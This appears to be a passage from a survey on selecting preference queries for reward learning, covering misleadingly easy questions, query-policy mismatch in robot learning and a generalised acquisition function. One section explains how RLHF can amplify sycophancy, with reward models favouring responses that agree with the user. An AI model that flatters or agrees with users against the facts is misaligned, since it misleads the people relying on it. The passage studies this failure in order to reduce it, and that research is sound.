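In an invented example, an annotator compares two travel plans. One is accurate but clumsy, and the other is fluent but sends the traveller to a museum on a day when it is closed. The question is meant to show whether the annotator cares more about accuracy or style. The software's model gives an annotator who cares about accuracy a 90% chance of picking the accurate plan, and one who cares about style a 10% chance. Under this model, the question is easy and its answer provides 0.53 bits of information.

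But most annotators don't notice the mistake, so even those who care about accuracy pick the fluent plan 80% of the time. The answer then provides only 0.014 bits of information. When an annotator picks the fluent plan, the software raises the probability that they care more about style from 50% to 90%, when it should raise that probability only to 53%. Annotators find the question easy and answer it consistently, and the learner infers that people don't care about accuracy.

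In a controlled fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people who saw an AI assistant's reasoning and verdicts tended to accept its mistakes, which is evidence that a plausible explanation can make judgments worse. The experiment didn't measure how easy people found the task, and it concerned facts instead of preferences, but annotators could be misled in the same way whenever they have to judge a claim they can't check.

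Methods that reward clear or quick answers could mislead the learner further when people choose a response for its fluency. A network that learns which pairs people can decide between will rate a pair as a good question even if the choice is easy only because a false response is fluent. Software that uses response times will treat a quick choice of that response as a strong preference for it.

Such errors can do harm even if the reward model also learns that some of the favoured responses are very bad. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines a related case, in which annotators prefer responses that agree with the user. It proves that even if annotators choose the agreeing response almost every time, the resulting reward model can give agreeing responses a lower average score than disagreeing ones. For example, suppose 99% of agreeing responses score 3, the other 1% score −400, and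 all disagreeing responses score 0. Annotators then choose the agreeing response 94% of the time, although the average score of agreeing responses is about −1. This low average does little to prevent sycophancy, because strong optimisation avoids the rare terrible responses and favours the many agreeing ones that score 3.

Collecting more answers won't correct a mistake that annotators share, so a designer can sample the quickest and most confident answers, have someone check the facts, and ask the annotators again. If many of them change their minds, the question was easy only because they had missed something. Mixing in pairs with a known factual error would also show how often annotators overlook one.

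### Easy questions that don't affect behaviour

A person can answer a question easily and correctly, and the answer can improve the reward model, without improving the system's behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that is struggling to pick up blocks. The software asks a person about behaviour that could hurt someone. The answer improves the reward model, but the robot still doesn't know how to grasp a block.

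To test this, Hu and colleagues had a simulated agent learn to cross a square as quickly as possible. They compared three ways of choosing clips for the queries: at random, by disagreement between reward models, and from the agent's most recent attempts. The first two mostly selected clips of places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned substantially better with clips from its recent attempts. The researchers suggest that this mismatch with the current policy explains why selecting by disagreement often does little better than selecting at random.

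One proposed remedy is to ask only about recent behaviour, which existing software can do simply by storing fewer clips. On simulated walking and running tasks, performance declined when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the full history instead. The researchers argue that old recordings contain high-reward behaviour only by chance, so the extra variety is rarely worth the questions it uses up.

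Asking only about recent behaviour may make the questions harder to answer, though. Two recent attempts by one policy often look alike, which is why Kadokawa and colleagues compared new policies with older ones. A designer could choose the recent attempts that differ most clearly, or compare a recent attempt with an older one that differs in a way that still matters. Another drawback is that the reward model becomes accurate only for what the agent currently does, so the person has to keep answering questions as the agent changes.

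#### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues) addresses the problem in the rule for selecting questions. Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even when different weights would lead to the same behaviour. An earlier rule, from 2020, chooses the two candidate sets of weights for which mistaking one for the other would have the worst consequences, and compares the best trajectory under each. But it requires finding the best trajectory for every candidate, which is often impractical.

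Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer define a function $f(\omega, \omega')$ that measures how similar two sets of weights are in the ways that matter, such as how they rank a set of trajectories. The software then picks the query $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\omega,\omega'}\left[P(q \mid Q, \omega)\,P(q \mid Q, \omega')\,f(\omega, \omega')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[P(q \mid Q, \omega)\right]}$$

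This is the average similarity between two candidates drawn at random after the person has answered. The formula's probabilities give more weight to candidates that fit each answer, so the software can reuse the same sample of candidates for every question it evaluates.

Suppose the plate robot doesn't know whether its owner prefers speed or safety, or whether the owner would want it to give way to a cat. All four combinations are equally likely, and the owner has no cat. Let $f$ be 1 if two candidates lead to the same behaviour in this home, and 0 otherwise:

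| Question | Answers that match the owner's preference | Information gain | Generalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you want me to give way to a cat? | 98% | 0.86 bits | 0.50 |
| Do you prefer a fast reach or a safe one? | 85% | 0.39 bits | 0.745 |

Information gain is higher for the question about the cat, which is easier and teaches the robot more about the owner. But the answer doesn't change what the robot does, so the score stays at 0.50. The generalised rule picks the harder question, but it still avoids questions that people answer at random, because such answers don't change the candidates' probabilities. With a particular choice of $f$, the rule is the same as information gain.

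Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on three problems where the learner asked questions in one setting and used its reward function in another. The first used artificial data. In the second, the learner asked about one robot arm that feeds a patient and used the learned reward for another. In the third, it asked about comments on a veterinary forum and then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum. In all three, versions of the rule did better than information gain on the similarity measures they were designed for, and usually on the other measures too.

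The forum test suggests that a designer can keep questions easy but relevant by asking about short or familiar texts and choosing the questions that best predict preferences about long or specialised ones. But the simulated people used the same weights on both forums and gave the answer that fitted their values about 95% of the time. Real readers may want different things from advice about a sick dog and an argument about free will, in which case easy questions about the advice would not predict their preferences about the argument well.
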